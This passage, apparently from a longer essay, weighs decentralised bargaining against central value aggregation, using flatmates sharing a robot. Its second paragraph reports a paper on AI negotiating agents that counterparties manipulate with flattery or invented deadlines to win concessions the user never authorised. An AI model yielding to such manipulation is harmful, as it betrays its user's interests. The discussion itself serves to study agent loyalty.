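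The critics would instead let people bargain with each other. Trade already directs resources towards what people want without anyone collecting all their values in one place. Even states, which have no government above them, usually prefer compromise to war because war is so destructive. The critics accept that central decisions are sometimes necessary, but think that redistributing wealth may be the better remedy for unequal bargaining power.

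AI agents could make such bargaining easier. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes services that already negotiate bills or book restaurants for their users. The person on the other end may have opposing interests and flatter the agent or invent a deadline to win concessions that its user never authorised. The paper argues that researchers have neglected the agent's duty to stay loyal to its user. In the flat, Ana and Ben could each have such an agent, and the two agents could reach a deal over the loom and the darkroom without measuring either person's empowerment in bits.

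But the result would depend on what each person brought to the negotiation. If Ana had a better agent or owned more of the flat, she would again have an advantage, this time in the bargaining. Giving the residents equal, tradeable hours of the robot's time would reduce that advantage. Their agents could still deadlock over what was fair, as the learning agents in earlier experiments did.

Before people can trade, someone must also have settled who may do what. Ben can sell Ana the right to put boxes in his passage only if the passage is his. If Ana is already allowed to block it, he has to pay her to keep it clear. A deal between the two of them can also ignore Cleo, who needs the same passage when her leg heals. Decentralised bargaining therefore needs a shared decision about where each person's control begins, even though it doesn't need a central system to add up or multiply everyone's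 scores.
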